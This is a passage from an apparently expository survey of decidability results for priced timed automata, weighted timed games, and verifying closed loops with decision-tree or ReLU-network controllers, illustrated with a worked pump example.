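The simplex automaton bounds the memory the search needs. If all the observers are costs, repeating a loop never helps meet a target, so every loop count can be 0. The totals of the whole-number runs are then constants, and only linear inequalities in the weights remain. Any solvable system of linear inequalities has a solution in fractions with reasonably short numerators and denominators. So if any run meets the target, some run meets it by taking every edge at a time that is a multiple of 1/g, where the number of digits in g is polynomial in the size of the input. An algorithm can guess that run one edge at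 a time, keeping only the current state and totals in memory.

If all the observers are rewards, repeating a loop never makes a target harder to reach. If a loop increases some reward in one of the whole-number runs with positive weight, repeating it often enough pushes that reward past any target, so the algorithm can ignore that target. Loops add nothing to the remaining rewards, so these are constants and the inequalities are linear again.

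Fränzle and colleagues conclude that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the observers are all costs or all rewards. Ordinary reachability, the special case in which every run satisfies the limits, is also PSPACE-complete.

With both costs and rewards, a loop that helps to meet a reward target may also break a cost limit, so neither shortcut works. Scoones, Shirmohammadi and Worrell (2024), in *Reachability for Multi-Priced Timed Automata with Positive and Negative Rates*, note that there is also no longer an explicit bound on the size of the fractions. This is because clocks in the undecidability proof may need values of 1/n for an n that no algorithm can bound in advance.

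### Two or three mixed observers

For small numbers of observers, Fränzle and colleagues eliminate the weights from the system instead of the loop counts. With two costs, x and y, and one reward, z, the acceptable totals form a region T given by x ≤ a, y ≤ b and z ≥ c. Four whole-number runs supply the corners of a tetrahedron, and the question is whether some reachable tetrahedron touches T. Since T extends upwards without limit, it touches a tetrahedron only if it touches one of the triangular faces. A triangle can touch T in three ways:

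- a corner of the triangle lies in T;
- a side of the triangle crosses one of the two vertical faces of T, at x = a or y = b;
- the vertical edge of T, where x = a and y = b, passes through the triangle.

These conditions involve only the coordinates of the triangle's corners, which are whole numbers. The vertical edge passes through a triangle with corners p, q and r only if the point (a, b, c) lies on or below the triangle's plane. This depends on the sign of the determinant with columns q − p, r − p and (a, b, c) − p, whose expansion contains products of three unknowns.

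If no side of the triangle touches T, one of its corners must lie in a particular bounded region. That region contains finitely many points with whole-number coordinates, so the algorithm can try each one as p. Once p is fixed, the last column of the determinant is constant, and the only products left are of one coordinate of q and one of r. Crossings between the triangle's sides and the faces of T also lead to a quadratic inequality, and the other conditions are linear.

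In each case the algorithm must decide whether some whole numbers satisfy one quadratic inequality and several linear ones. A theorem of Grunewald and Segal gives a method for this. The same approach works for two rewards and one cost. With two observers, the geometry is planar and all the conditions are linear.

The theorem permits only one quadratic constraint, and four observers appear to require more. In four dimensions, the corresponding determinant has an extra column, so fixing one corner still leaves products of three unknowns. Fränzle and colleagues report that their technique does not seem to lead to any class of constraints known to be decidable, and that no general algorithm is known even for systems with two different quadratic terms.

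The undecidability proof uses many more than four observers, so it does not prove that the problem is undecidable for four. Fränzle and colleagues still give three as the limit of their exact result in the 2022 journal version of their paper. Later work by Scoones and colleagues allows any number of observers, but its algorithm solves only the gap problem.

### Solving the gap problem by rounding

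A tolerance makes the bilinear system solvable because the algorithm can treat loop counts as real numbers and round them afterwards. The difficulty is that rounding a loop count up also raises the costs. Fränzle and colleagues keep this increase below ε by separating large weights from small ones. With d observers, k loops and a largest coefficient of μ in the cost limits, they set the boundary at

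θ = ε / ((d + 1)kμ).

For each family of counter values, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. It tries every way of dividing the weights into small ones (at most θ) and large ones (at least θ).
2. If a cost limit c contains the product of a loop count n and a large weight, then n can be at most c/θ, rounded up. The algorithm tries every value of n up to that bound.
3. It lets the remaining loop counts be any real numbers from 0 upwards and looks for a solution that meets every cost limit with ε to spare. Algorithms can solve such systems when all the unknowns are real numbers.
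4. If it finds a solution, it rounds every remaining loop count up to a whole number.

Rounding up can only increase the rewards. The rounded loop counts multiply only small weights in the cost limits, so each cost rises by at most (d + 1)kμθ = ε. The spare ε in the limits covers this increase. For example, rounding a loop count from 7.3 to 8, with a weight of 0.01 and a coefficient of 2, raises the cost by 0.014. The rounded solution therefore describes a run that meets the target, and the algorithm can answer "dominated". If the algorithm finds no solution for any family and any division of the weights, then no run beats the target by ε, and it can answer "not dominated".

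The conference version of the paper shows only that the gap problem is decidable. In the journal version, Fränzle and colleagues state that it can be solved in exponential time for any number and mixture of observers. An algorithm can also approximate the Pareto curve as closely as the user wants by solving the gap problem for many targets.

### Observers that can decrease

Some quantities go down as well as up. If a solar panel supplies the pump with 2 units of energy an hour, the pump's net energy use grows at rate 1 in fast mode and −1 in slow mode. A four-hour run that switches from fast to slow after t hours has a net use of t − (4 − t) = 2t − 4. Scoones and colleagues extend the theory to observers like this one and to limits on the difference between two ordinary observers.

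If rates can be negative, the exact problem is undecidable even when every observer is a cost, because reversing a reward's sign turns it into a cost. Rounding up loop counts also no longer works for the gap problem, because a higher count can reduce a reward.

Scoones and colleagues instead use the *Flatness Theorem*, which states that a convex polyhedron contains a point with whole-number coordinates if it is wide enough in every whole-number direction. Once the weights are fixed, the acceptable loop counts form a convex polyhedron. The algorithm first looks for weights that make this polyhedron wide enough, with ε to spare in each limit. If it finds them, a whole-number solution exists.

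If it doesn't, every solution with ε to spare must satisfy one of a finite list of equations, such as n₁ − 2n₂ = 3. The algorithm can use each equation to eliminate one loop count and start again with a smaller system. There are finitely many loop counts, so this ends. The method puts the gap problem in NEXP for any number of observers with positive and negative rates.

An observer's target applies only to its total at the end of the run. If no rate is negative, a cost that ends within its limit has been within it throughout. When rates can be negative, a limit on a battery's final charge would not rule out the battery running flat halfway through a job and recharging by the end.

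### Controllers whose closed loop is a timed automaton

These results apply to a learned controller if the closed loop is still a timed automaton, which can be the case when the controller is a decision tree that compares clocks with constants. The pump controller described earlier aims to switch after 1 hour but may be 0.2 hours early or late. If time is measured in units of 12 minutes, its guard becomes 4 ≤ x ≤ 6 and the job ends at x = 20, so all the constants are whole numbers.

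The bilinear system confirms that no run of this pump keeps energy at or below 5.8 and output at or above 5.1. With weight λ on the latest switch, the energy limit requires 5.6 + 0.8λ ≤ 5.8, so λ ≤ 1/4, while the output limit requires 4.8 + 0.4λ ≥ 5.1, so λ ≥ 3/4.

Conjunctive claims are easier because they split into one check per limit. Each check involves only costs or only rewards, and polynomial memory is enough even for a claim with dozens of limits. The undecidability result applies only to claims that relate costs and rewards within a run.

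The gap problem can prove some of those claims too. Suppose an engineer wants to show that no run of the original pump uses at least 7 units of energy while yielding at most 5 units of output. The engineer swaps cost and reward, so energy becomes the reward and output becomes the cost. With a tolerance of 0.1, the answer "not dominated" for the target (7, 5) would not rule out a bad run that just reached the limits.

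The engineer should therefore use the target (6.9, 5.1), because any bad run would beat it by 0.1. Meeting this target would require a switch after at least 1.45 hours and at most 1.1 hours, which is impossible. The algorithm must therefore return "not dominated", which proves the claim.

The method needs some margin to prove that a property holds. No pump run uses more than 6 units of energy while yielding less than 5 units of output, but the run that switches at 1 hour has totals of exactly 6 and 5. For any tolerance ε the engineer chooses, that run uses ε more energy and yields ε less output than the loosened target (6 − ε, 5 + ε), so the algorithm must return "dominated" and the proof fails.

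A deadline makes the exact problem decidable for any number of observers. If every accepting run ends within T time units, each total of a whole-number run is a whole number no larger than T times the highest rate. Accepting runs of the simplex automaton can therefore reach only finitely many combinations of totals. An algorithm can list these combinations and solve a set of linear inequalities for each, although the list may be extremely long. The undecidability proof does not apply, because its loops take an amount of time that cannot be bounded in advance. An engineer can give any model a deadline by adding one clock that no edge resets, but the answer then covers only runs that finish by the deadline.

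If the controller makes every choice in the plant, the algorithms can also help to find one. A run that meets the target is then a schedule that the controller can follow, such as switching the pump after 1 hour to meet (6, 5). If the environment also makes choices, one such run is not enough, and finding a controller requires solving a timed game.

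## The best cost a controller can guarantee against an adversary

A *weighted timed game* is a timed game with costs. Its *value* is the lowest cost that the controller can guarantee, whatever the environment does. No algorithm can compute the value of every such game, even if the games all have two clocks and end within 3 time units, but algorithms exist for several restricted classes.

### Weighted timed games

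A weighted timed game is a timed automaton in which each location belongs to one of two players, the controller or the environment. *(Un)Decidability of Two-Clock Weighted Timed Games* (Guilmant, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2025) gives each location a whole-number weight, which is its cost per time unit, and each edge a weight that is added to the cost whenever the edge is taken. The owner of the current location decides how long to wait and which edge to take. The controller tries to reach a target location at the lowest possible cost. The environment tries to keep the controller from reaching a target or, failing that, to make the cost high. A play that never reaches a target has infinite cost.

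The pump becomes a game if demand is uncertain. Suppose the controller runs the pump in fast mode for t hours, at 3 units of energy an hour, and the environment then immediately sets the demand for the rest of the 4-hour job. If demand is low, the controller flushes a filter, which takes 2 units, and runs the pump in slow mode at 1 unit an hour. If demand is high, a backup pump takes over at 5 units an hour. The job uses

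- 3t + 2 + (4 − t) = 6 + 2t units if demand is low;
- 3t + 5(4 − t) = 20 − 2t units if demand is high.

The environment picks the larger total, so the controller does best by making the two totals equal. Both are 13 at t = 3.5, so the value of the game is 13. Switching after 3 or 4 hours guarantees only a total of at most 14. For one player with a single cost, whole-number times were enough, but against an adversary the controller may need fractional ones.

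A *strategy* specifies what a player does after every possible history of play. The value is the infimum, over the controller's strategies, of the highest cost that the environment can cause. An infimum is necessary because the controller may be able to approach the best cost without reaching it. If the original pump could switch only when x > 1, its energy use could come as close to 6 as we like but never equal 6.

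The *value problem* is to decide whether the value is at most a given number c. The *existence problem* is to decide whether some strategy guarantees a cost of at most c. For the pump that must switch after x = 1, with c = 6, the answer to the value problem is yes and the answer to the existence problem is no.

### Verifying a controller and verifying that it is near-optimal

Once we fix the controller, only the environment's choices remain. If the closed loop is a timed automaton, an algorithm can find its worst-case cost, because this is a one-player problem with a single observer. For example, a controller that switches at 1.5 hours uses 9 units if demand is low and 17 if it is high, so it guarantees a cost of at most 17.

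This calculation doesn't compare the controller with others, and another one guarantees 13. To prove, for example, that this controller's guarantee is within 1 unit of the best possible, we need a lower bound on the value. That bound must hold for every strategy, including those that remember the entire history.

A strategy for the environment can provide that bound. In the pump game, the environment can choose high demand if the pump switches before 3.5 hours and low demand otherwise. This forces every controller to use at least 13 units, so the controller that switches at 3.5 hours is optimal.

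Games in which each location has one owner are *determined*, meaning that the lowest cost the controller can guarantee equals the highest cost the environment can force, up to an arbitrarily small error. This cost is the game's value. If a controller's guarantee is less than 1 unit above the value, some environment strategy proves that no controller can improve on it by more than 1 unit, although that strategy may be too complicated to find or write down.

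### How two clocks simulate a computer

In 2005, Brihaye, Bruyère and Raskin gave the first undecidability proof for these games, showing that the existence problem is undecidable with five clocks. Bouyer, Brihaye and Markey reduced the number of clocks to three a year later, and in 2015 Bouyer, Jaziri and Markey proved that the value problem is also undecidable with three clocks. Guilmant and colleagues then proved both problems undecidable with two clocks, even if no weight is negative and every play lasts at most 3 time units.

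Their proof turns any two-counter machine into a game in which the controller has to simulate the machine. If the counters hold c and d after n steps, the clocks should read

x = 1 − 1/(2ᶜ3ᵈ5ⁿ) and y = 0.

Initially x = 0. Adding 1 to the first counter takes x to 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and then adding 1 to the second takes it to 1 − 1/150, or about 0.993. Because of the factor 5ⁿ, x increases at every step, even when a counter goes down. The controller can therefore update x just by waiting, and the simulation takes less than 1 time unit however many steps it has.

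Each instruction requires the controller to wait for a particular fraction of the remaining distance, 1 − x. The fraction is 9/10 for adding 1 to the first counter and 3/5 for subtracting 1 from it. Guards cannot enforce these delays, so the proof relies on the environment to enforce them.

While the controller waits, y measures the delay. The environment may then end the game through either of two exits. The first costs 64 + 30e if the delay was too long by e, and the second costs 64 + 30e if it was too short by e. Both cost 64 if the delay was correct. For example, if the controller waited 0.8 instead of 0.9 in the first step, the environment could end the game through the second exit at a cost of 67.

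The controller must also report whether a counter is zero, and the environment can challenge the report. If the controller reports that the first counter is zero, it has to turn 1/(2ᶜ3ᵈ5ⁿ) into exactly 1 by repeatedly multiplying by 3 and 5, which works only if c = 0. If it reports that the counter is not zero, it has to multiply by 2 at least once. The environment can punish an incorrect multiplication the same way it punishes an incorrect delay.

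The controller may leave the simulation at any time, for a total cost of 64 + (1 − x). If the machine never halts, the controller can continue for as long as it likes and bring the cost as close to 64 as it likes, so the value is at most 64. If the machine halts within N steps, the controller must either leave by then or make an error. Guilmant and colleagues prove that the environment can then force a cost of at least

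64 + 11/(12 × 30⁵ᴺ).

An algorithm that could decide whether the value is at most 64 would therefore solve the halting problem.

A deadline made the one-player problem decidable, but it doesn't help here because the controller can fit any number of steps into less than 1 time unit.

### Why a minimum cost per cycle helps

If a game has no cycles, an algorithm can work backwards from the target, computing the value at each location as a function of the clocks. It chooses the delay and edge with the lowest cost if the location belongs to the controller, and the highest cost if it belongs to the environment. Vialard (2025), in *Deciding the Value of Two-Clock Almost Non-Zeno Weighted Timed Games*, notes that these functions consist of finitely many linear pieces.

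Cycles are a problem because they allow plays of any length. But if every cycle costs at least 1 and some strategy guarantees a total cost of at most 20, no play under that strategy can complete more than 20 cycles. The algorithm can then unroll the game into a finite tree and work backwards as before. This also works if the minimum cost of a cycle is 0.01, except that the tree has to allow 2,000 cycles.

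Even when every cycle has a positive cost, a limit on the total cost does not necessarily limit the number of steps. In the two-clock simulation above, the first step costs 27 and the second costs 2.8, but all the steps together cost less than 30 however many there are.

A game with non-negative weights is *strictly non-Zeno* if every cycle has a total weight of at least 1. The name refers to Zeno's paradox, in which infinitely many steps have a finite total. For games that also have negative weights, the corresponding condition is *divergence*, which requires that within any part of the game where every location can reach every other, either all cycles have a total weight of at least 1 or all have a total weight of at most −1. The value problem is decidable for divergent games with any number of clocks.

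In an *almost non-Zeno* game, each cycle costs either zero or at least some fixed positive amount. An algorithm can check whether a game has this property and unroll the positive-cost cycles, but the zero-cost cycles remain. With three clocks, these cycles are enough to make the value problem undecidable, because the game built in the three-clock proof simulates the machine at zero cost and adds cost only for punishments.

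Vialard gives a three-clock example in which each trip around a zero-cost cycle brings a clock y closer to 1. Ending the game costs up to 1 + (1 − y), so the value is 1, but no fixed number of trips achieves that value. A backward computation that allows one more step in each round would never finish.

Vialard proves that this computation finishes for games with two clocks. She first modifies the free part of the game so that every edge inside it resets at least one clock. A single number between 0 and 1 then describes both clocks, and each round of the computation can change the value functions only by flattening parts of them, at heights set by the peaks and troughs of earlier functions. Only finitely many functions can arise this way, and they never increase between rounds, so they eventually stop changing.

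The algorithm takes triple-exponential time. Guilmant and colleagues extend the result to two-clock games with positive and negative weights, under a condition called *almost divergence*, which relaxes divergence by also allowing zero-cost cycles.

*Reaching as Cheap as Possible in 1-Clock Robust Weighted Timed Games* (Bertrand, Gautrin and Parreaux, 2026) reports that an algorithm can compute the value of games with one clock in exponential time, without any condition on cycles. It also reports that the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE.

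### Approximating the value

The two-clock proof depends on tiny differences in cost. For a machine that halts within 10 steps, the lower bound exceeds 64 by only about 10⁻⁷⁴. An engineer would usually accept an answer within 0.01 of the true value, so the *approximation problem* is to compute that value to within a given tolerance.

Bouyer, Jaziri and Markey solved this problem for almost non-Zeno games with any number of clocks, and Busatto-Gaston, Monmege and Reynier extended the solution to almost divergent games. In *Approximating the Value of Time-Bounded Weighted Timed Games*, Vialard and Ouaknine (2026) solve it for games with positive and negative weights in which every play ends by a fixed deadline. They prove that a small change in the initial clock values changes the value by at most a proportional amount. The best cost achievable within n steps therefore converges to the value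 as n grows, and they calculate how many steps a given tolerance requires. The running-time bound is a tower of four exponentials, so the result only shows what is possible in principle.

Without a deadline, no algorithm can approximate the best guaranteed cost in general if weights can be negative. *Inaproximability in Weighted Timed Games* (Guilmant and Ouaknine, 2024) proves this using *probabilistic automata*, which read a word one letter at a time and move to a random state after each letter. Even if we know that either some word leads to an accepting state with probability at least 1/2 or every word does so with probability at most 1/10, no algorithm can always tell which is the case.

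In the game, the controller chooses the letters, and clocks store the probability of being in each state. After each letter, the controller sets the new probabilities itself, and any error adds to the cost. It may go to the target only when the recorded probability of acceptance is at least 1/2. If some word is accepted with probability at least 1/2, the controller can choose it and make no errors, so the value is 0.

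Otherwise the controller has to raise the recorded probability from at most 0.1 to at least 0.5, so its errors total at least 0.4. The environment imposes a cost of M times the total error, where 1/M is the probability of each possible move in the automaton. The value is then at least 0.4M, so approximating it to within 0.1M would distinguish the two cases.

In the two-clock proof, penalizing an error ends the game, so the environment can penalize only one error. Here the game continues after each penalty, so a thousand tiny errors can cost as much as one large one. To make the penalty equal the exact difference between two clock values, the construction uses negative weights to subtract one value from the other. Guilmant and Ouaknine found no way to do this with non-negative weights, and conjectured that an algorithm can approximate the value of every game whose weights are all non-negative.

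That conjecture appears to be still open in October 2026, since Vialard and Ouaknine describe the result for almost divergent games as the strongest earlier one. The known results are:

| Games | Exact value | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| One clock | computable | not needed |
| Divergent | computable | not needed |
| Almost divergent, two clocks | computable | not needed |
| Almost divergent, three or more clocks | undecidable | possible |
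| With a deadline, two or more clocks | undecidable | possible |
| Non-negative weights only, two or more clocks | undecidable | conjectured possible |
| Weights of both signs, no other restriction | undecidable | impossible in general |

The impossibility result also applies to checking whether a controller is near-optimal. Multiplying every weight in Guilmant and Ouaknine's game by 5 makes the value either 0 or at least 2M. Suppose we then add an edge from the start directly to the target at a cost of M. A controller that always takes this edge guarantees a cost of M. It is optimal if the value without this edge is at least 2M, but M worse than optimal if that value is 0. No algorithm can always tell which is the case, so near-optimality can be undecidable even for a controller whose cost is trivial to verify.

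### Imprecise timing

These results assume that the controller acts exactly when it chooses. Bertrand and colleagues let the environment delay each of the controller's actions by up to p time units, and allow the controller to choose only actions that would remain possible throughout that delay. The *robust value* is the limit of the best guaranteed cost as p shrinks to 0, and it can differ from the exact value.

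In one of their examples, the environment owns the first location, which has weight −1, and must leave it by x = 1. The controller can then reach the target by an edge that costs 1 and requires x ≤ 1, or by one that costs 3 and requires x ≤ 2. With exact timing, the environment leaves at once, the controller takes the cost-1 edge and the value is 1. If the controller's action can be late, the environment can wait until x = 1, which leaves no margin for delay on the cost-1 edge. The total is then −1 + 3 = 2, plus any cost due to the delays.

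Bertrand and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide in doubly exponential time whether the robust value of a one-clock game is at most a given number. They assume that the clock is bounded and that no state has an exact value of minus infinity. Their method makes a copy of the game for each whole number up to the clock's bound. Copy a represents play in which the clock is at least a, and extra edges let the environment jump to a higher copy, where the controller has already missed some of its chances. The exact value of this larger game equals the robust value of the original, so they can apply the algorithm for exact one-clock games to it. The problem is undecidable in general for games with several clocks.

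### Games with several weights

A controller may have to guarantee limits on several quantities at once. Deciding whether such a controller exists is at least as hard as it is for a single cost limit, because the other limits could be trivial. The single-cost problem is undecidable for two clocks and a deadline, so the problem with several quantities is also undecidable in that case.

As in the one-player case, solving a separate problem for each quantity isn't enough. Suppose the backup pump yields 1 unit of output an hour, like the slow mode, so that output is 4 + t whatever the demand. Switching at 3.5 hours guarantees energy use of at most 13 units, and staying in fast mode to the end guarantees 8 units of output, but no controller guarantees both.

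A single game with a combined weight can sometimes prove that no controller can meet both limits. Any controller that met both would keep energy minus twice the output at or below 13 − 16 = −3. But this quantity is −2 if demand is low and 12 − 4t if demand is high, so the environment can force it to be at least −2 by choosing low demand. Since the job has a deadline, an approximation algorithm with a tolerance smaller than 1/2 could also prove this. If the combined value had been −3 or less, the test would have been inconclusive.

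## Putting a learned controller in the loop

A learned controller replaces the free choice of strategy in a timed game with one fixed function, whose form determines which algorithms still work for the closed loop. If the controller is a decision tree that compares single clocks with constants, the closed loop is still a timed automaton. If it is a neural network that reads four clocks, reachability can be undecidable. Reachability can also be undecidable for a network that reads no clocks, unless the number of steps is limited. With such a limit, algorithms can decide questions about safety, reward or both, although the computation may grow exponentially.

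### Decision trees that read clocks

Suppose an operator can report high demand at any time, and each report resets a clock y. Every half hour, a learned decision tree reads y and the clock x, which shows the time since the job began. The tree has three leaves:

- if x ≤ 1.5 hours, stay in fast mode;
- if x > 1.5 and y ≤ 0.5, stay in fast mode;
- if x > 1.5 and y > 0.5, switch to slow mode.

To build the closed loop, we measure time in half-hours, so the thresholds become 3 and 1 and the job ends at x = 8. We add a clock z with the invariant z ≤ 1 to force a decision every half hour. We then replace the edge from Fast to Slow with one edge per leaf. Each of these edges resets z, and its guard combines z = 1 with the leaf's conditions. The edge to Slow has the guard z = 1, x > 3 and y > 1, and the other two edges lead back to Fast. We also add an edge from Fast to Done at x = 8 for jobs that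 never switch. The result is a timed automaton with three clocks, so the region method applies.

The same construction works for any tree whose tests compare one clock with a rational number. A tree with 1,000 leaves adds at most 1,000 edges to each location where the controller acts. Training often produces thresholds with many decimals, and converting them to integers makes the constants larger. Three decimals can multiply every constant by 1,000, which raises the bound on the number of regions by a factor of almost 1,000ⁿ for n clocks. Reachability stays in PSPACE because memory use is measured against the input size, which depends on the number of digits in each constant.

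Fränzle and colleagues' algorithms for cost and reward limits allow only guards with ≤ or ≥. An engineer can replace x > 3 with x ≥ 3, which lets the automaton follow either leaf when x is exactly 3. This adds runs without removing any, so any limit that holds on every run of the new automaton also holds for the real controller.

### Neural networks and slanted boundaries

The most common building block of neural networks is the *ReLU neuron*, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and replaces negative results with 0, using the function ReLU(s) = max(s, 0). A single neuron can compute ReLU(x + y − 1), which is positive exactly when x + y > 1. A controller that acts when this output becomes positive has a slanted boundary, the line x + y = 1, whereas a tree's boundaries are horizontal and vertical. Slanted boundaries arise when a controller compares the time elapsed on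 one clock with the time left on another, since x > 1 − y is the same as x + y > 1.

Ordinary regions are too coarse for a boundary of the form x + y = c. The clock values (0.1, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.7) belong to the same region, but their sums are 0.3 and 1.3, so they lie on opposite sides of x + y = 1. Boundaries of the form x − y = c do not cause this problem, because the difference between two clocks stays constant until one of them resets, while their sum grows at rate 2.

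Bérard and Dufourd (2000), in *Timed automata and additive clock constraints*, studied whether reachability is decidable when guards can compare x + y with a constant. It is decidable with two clocks, because a finer but still finite division of the plane into regions works. With four clocks it is undecidable, even if x + y = 1 is the only test on a sum. They left the case of three clocks open.

Their proof uses the fact that a guard such as x + y = 1 can halve a length of time. Suppose a clock u is never reset, a clock x resets at each event, and the next event happens when u + x = 1. If the last event was at time t, then after a delay d the clocks show u = t + d and x = d. The next event requires t + 2d = 1, so d = (1 − t)/2, which is half the time remaining until 1. The events happen at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. No automaton with only ordinary guards can force this sequence, because the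 exact times it can force are all multiples of one fixed fraction.

To simulate a two-counter machine, Bérard and Dufourd represent a counter value n by n events within one time unit, at 1/2, 3/4 and so on up to 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The counters alternate, so each has a new sequence every two time units. One clock marks the time units and another produces the halving sequence. A third resets at the last event of a counter's sequence, so it reads exactly 2 when the counter's next sequence reaches the same length. If the counter's value is 2, for example, this clock resets at time 0.75 and reads 2 at time 2.75.

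To keep the counter unchanged, the automaton ends the new sequence at that event. To add 1, it continues for one more event. To subtract 1, it resets the clock for the next comparison one event earlier. The fourth clock does the same for the other counter.

A network that reads the clocks continuously can trigger edges when x + y reaches 1, so no algorithm can decide reachability for every closed loop in which a network reads four clocks this way.

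### Tables, rounded readings and a limit on decisions

An engineer can sometimes turn the closed loop back into a timed automaton by tabulating the network's decisions. Suppose the controller decides, and clocks reset, only at whole-number times. Every clock then has a whole-number value at each decision, so the engineer can run the network once for each combination of values and turn each answer into an edge with a guard such as x = 12, y = 7, z = 30.

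Three clocks with integer values from 0 to 100 have 101³ = 1,030,301 combinations. Evaluating all of them at one millisecond each takes about 17 minutes. Six such clocks have about 10¹² combinations, which would take about 34 years. The engineer also needs an upper limit on each clock, because a network's output may differ between 1,000 and 1,001 even though guards give the same result for all values above their largest constant.

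Designers often choose a network to avoid storing a large table. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) describe a collision-avoidance controller for unmanned aircraft whose lookup tables take up over 2 gigabytes. The 45 networks that approximate these tables need about 3 megabytes. Decision trees can also save space, and they are easier than networks to convert into guards. In *SOS*, Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) replaced a cruise-control strategy listing almost 6 million configurations with a tree of about 2,713 nodes.

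The table method fails for the pump if operators can report high demand at any moment, because y may then be 0.3 at a decision. One remedy is to give the network only the whole-number part of each clock. Its decision is then the same for all values of y that satisfy the guard 3 ≤ y < 4. The closed loop is a timed automaton again, but the controller receives coarser information.

If the network must read exact times, limiting the number of decisions also makes reachability decidable. This is a deduction from *Timed Automata and the Theory of Real Numbers* (1999), which proves that a formula about the addition of real numbers can describe exactly which clock values a timed automaton can reach from which others. The same kind of formula can describe a ReLU network with rational weights, since the network uses only addition, multiplication by fixed fractions and comparisons with 0. One formula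 can therefore cover ten decisions by alternating ten copies of the network with the plant's behaviour between decisions. An algorithm can decide whether a given formula of this kind is true.

A deadline limits the number of decisions a controller can make if it acts every half hour, but not necessarily if it monitors the clocks continuously. For example, the halving sequence above has infinitely many events before time 1.

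### ReLU networks as piecewise-linear maps

Each ReLU neuron is either inactive, with output 0, or active, with output equal to its weighted sum. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network computes a linear function of its input plus a constant. The inputs that produce this pattern form a polyhedron. A ReLU network is therefore a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces. A network with h hidden neurons has at most 2ʰ patterns, although many may be impossible.

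As an example, suppose the pump draws its output from a tank that holds w units of water at the start, with w between 5 and 9. The network reads w and chooses the switching time

t = ReLU(w − 5) − ReLU(w − 8).

The pump uses 4 + 2t units of energy and leaves w − (4 + t) units of water in the tank. There are two pieces to check:

- If 5 ≤ w ≤ 8, then t = w − 5. The job uses 2w − 6 units of energy and leaves 1 unit of water.
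- If 8 ≤ w ≤ 9, then t = 3. The job uses 10 units of energy and leaves w − 7 units of water.

The tank therefore never runs dry. The trade-off claim is that no run uses more than 9 units of energy while leaving more than 1.5 units of water. It holds throughout the first piece, where only 1 unit of water is left, but fails in the second, where the pump uses 10 units of energy and leaves 2 units of water if w = 9. Checking the claim on each piece requires only linear inequalities.

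Repeated decisions make the number of pieces grow quickly. If a network with 20 hidden neurons makes ten decisions in a row, stacking ten copies gives a network with 200 hidden neurons and up to 2²⁰⁰ patterns. Good solvers rule out most patterns without examining them, but because the problem is NP-complete, probably no algorithm can do so efficiently in every case.

### How a network simulates a two-counter machine

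If the number of decisions has no limit, neither does the number of copies, and reachability is undecidable. This is because for any two-counter machine, Schilling and Zimmermann can build a network that carries out one step of the machine. The network has one part for each instruction except STOP, and the parts work in parallel.

The part for line ℓ needs a signal a that is 1 if the current line number p equals ℓ and 0 otherwise. Since line numbers are whole numbers, one suitable formula is

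a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − p)).

If the instruction concerns a counter c, its part can then compute the new values as follows:

| Instruction | New line number | New counter |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | p + a | c + a |
| Subtract 1 | p + a | ReLU(c − a) |
| Jump to line m if c = 0 | p + a + (m − ℓ − 1) × ReLU(a − c) | c |

When a = 0, each formula returns its input unchanged. In the jump, ReLU(a − c) is 1 only if the machine is at line ℓ and c is 0. The new line number is then ℓ + 1 + (m − ℓ − 1) = m.

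For a machine with k lines, including STOP, the network has k − 1 parts and adds their outputs. One part makes the change and the other k − 2 return their input, so the network subtracts k − 2 copies of the input from the sum.

The earlier three-line program loops forever, adding 1 to the first counter at line 0 and jumping back from line 1. From (0, 0, 0), the part for line 0 returns (1, 1, 0) and the part for line 1 returns (0, 0, 0). Their sum minus one copy of the input is (1, 1, 0). In the next step, the two parts return (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Subtracting (1, 1, 0) from their sum leaves (0, 1, 0), which means the program is back at line 0 with 1 in the first counter.

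A network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights can simulate any two-counter machine, though its layers become wider as the program grows. Restricting the network to a single hidden layer doesn't prevent this. Schilling and Zimmermann place the six hidden layers side by side in one wide layer and feed each layer's results back into the next pass. Seven passes of the new network replace one pass of the old one, and a 1 that moves around a ring of seven extra values marks the passes that complete a step. In this version, the number of inputs and outputs grows with the program.

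### Searching for an unsafe run

If the plant is simple enough, an algorithm can still find a run to the target whenever one exists. With a single initial state, it only has to simulate the loop. With infinitely many, it has to track sets of states, so Schilling and Zimmermann use automata to describe those sets.

They write real numbers in binary, as infinite sequences of digits, and use *Büchi automata* to check relations between them. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that accepts an infinite sequence if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. By reading the digits of several numbers in parallel, it can check whether one number is the sum of two others, whether one is a fixed fraction of another, or whether a linear inequality holds. Sälzer and colleagues had already shown that a Büchi automaton can also check whether a given output is the correct output of a given ReLU network.

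If another Büchi automaton describes the plant, an algorithm can combine the two into an automaton for one step of the closed loop, then for two steps, and so on. After each step, it checks whether any initial state leads to the target. Reachability is therefore semi-decidable for such plants. These include plants with a fixed control period and finitely many modes, where the next state in each mode is a linear function of the current state and action, and linear conditions select the next mode. Models of adaptive cruise control can take this form.

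### Decision trees beyond clocks

A timed automaton controlled by a decision tree is still a timed automaton, because its clocks all advance at rate 1 and can only be reset to 0. If the tree's actions can instead raise and lower the variables it reads, the tree can simulate a computer.

*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that reachability without a horizon is undecidable even for trees whose tests all have the form x ≤ c. The proof encodes a two-counter machine, whose halting problem is undecidable. The state consists of the two counters and the line number. In discrete time, the plant adds the chosen action to the state, and in continuous time the action is the rate at which the state changes. To add 1 to the first counter and move to the next line, a leaf chooses the action (1, 0, 1). For an instruction at line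 ℓ that jumps to line m if the first counter is 0, the tree tests whether that counter is at most 0, and chooses (0, 0, m − ℓ) if it is and (0, 0, 1) otherwise.

With a horizon, verifying that such a loop reaches its goal and avoids all errors is PSPACE-complete. Schilling and colleagues prove hardness by simulating a Turing machine confined to the tape cells of its input. A separate variable stores each cell's symbol, and two more store the machine's state and head position. The tree branches on the state, then the position, then the symbol there, and each leaf applies the matching rule. With three states, three positions and four symbols, the tree has 36 leaves.

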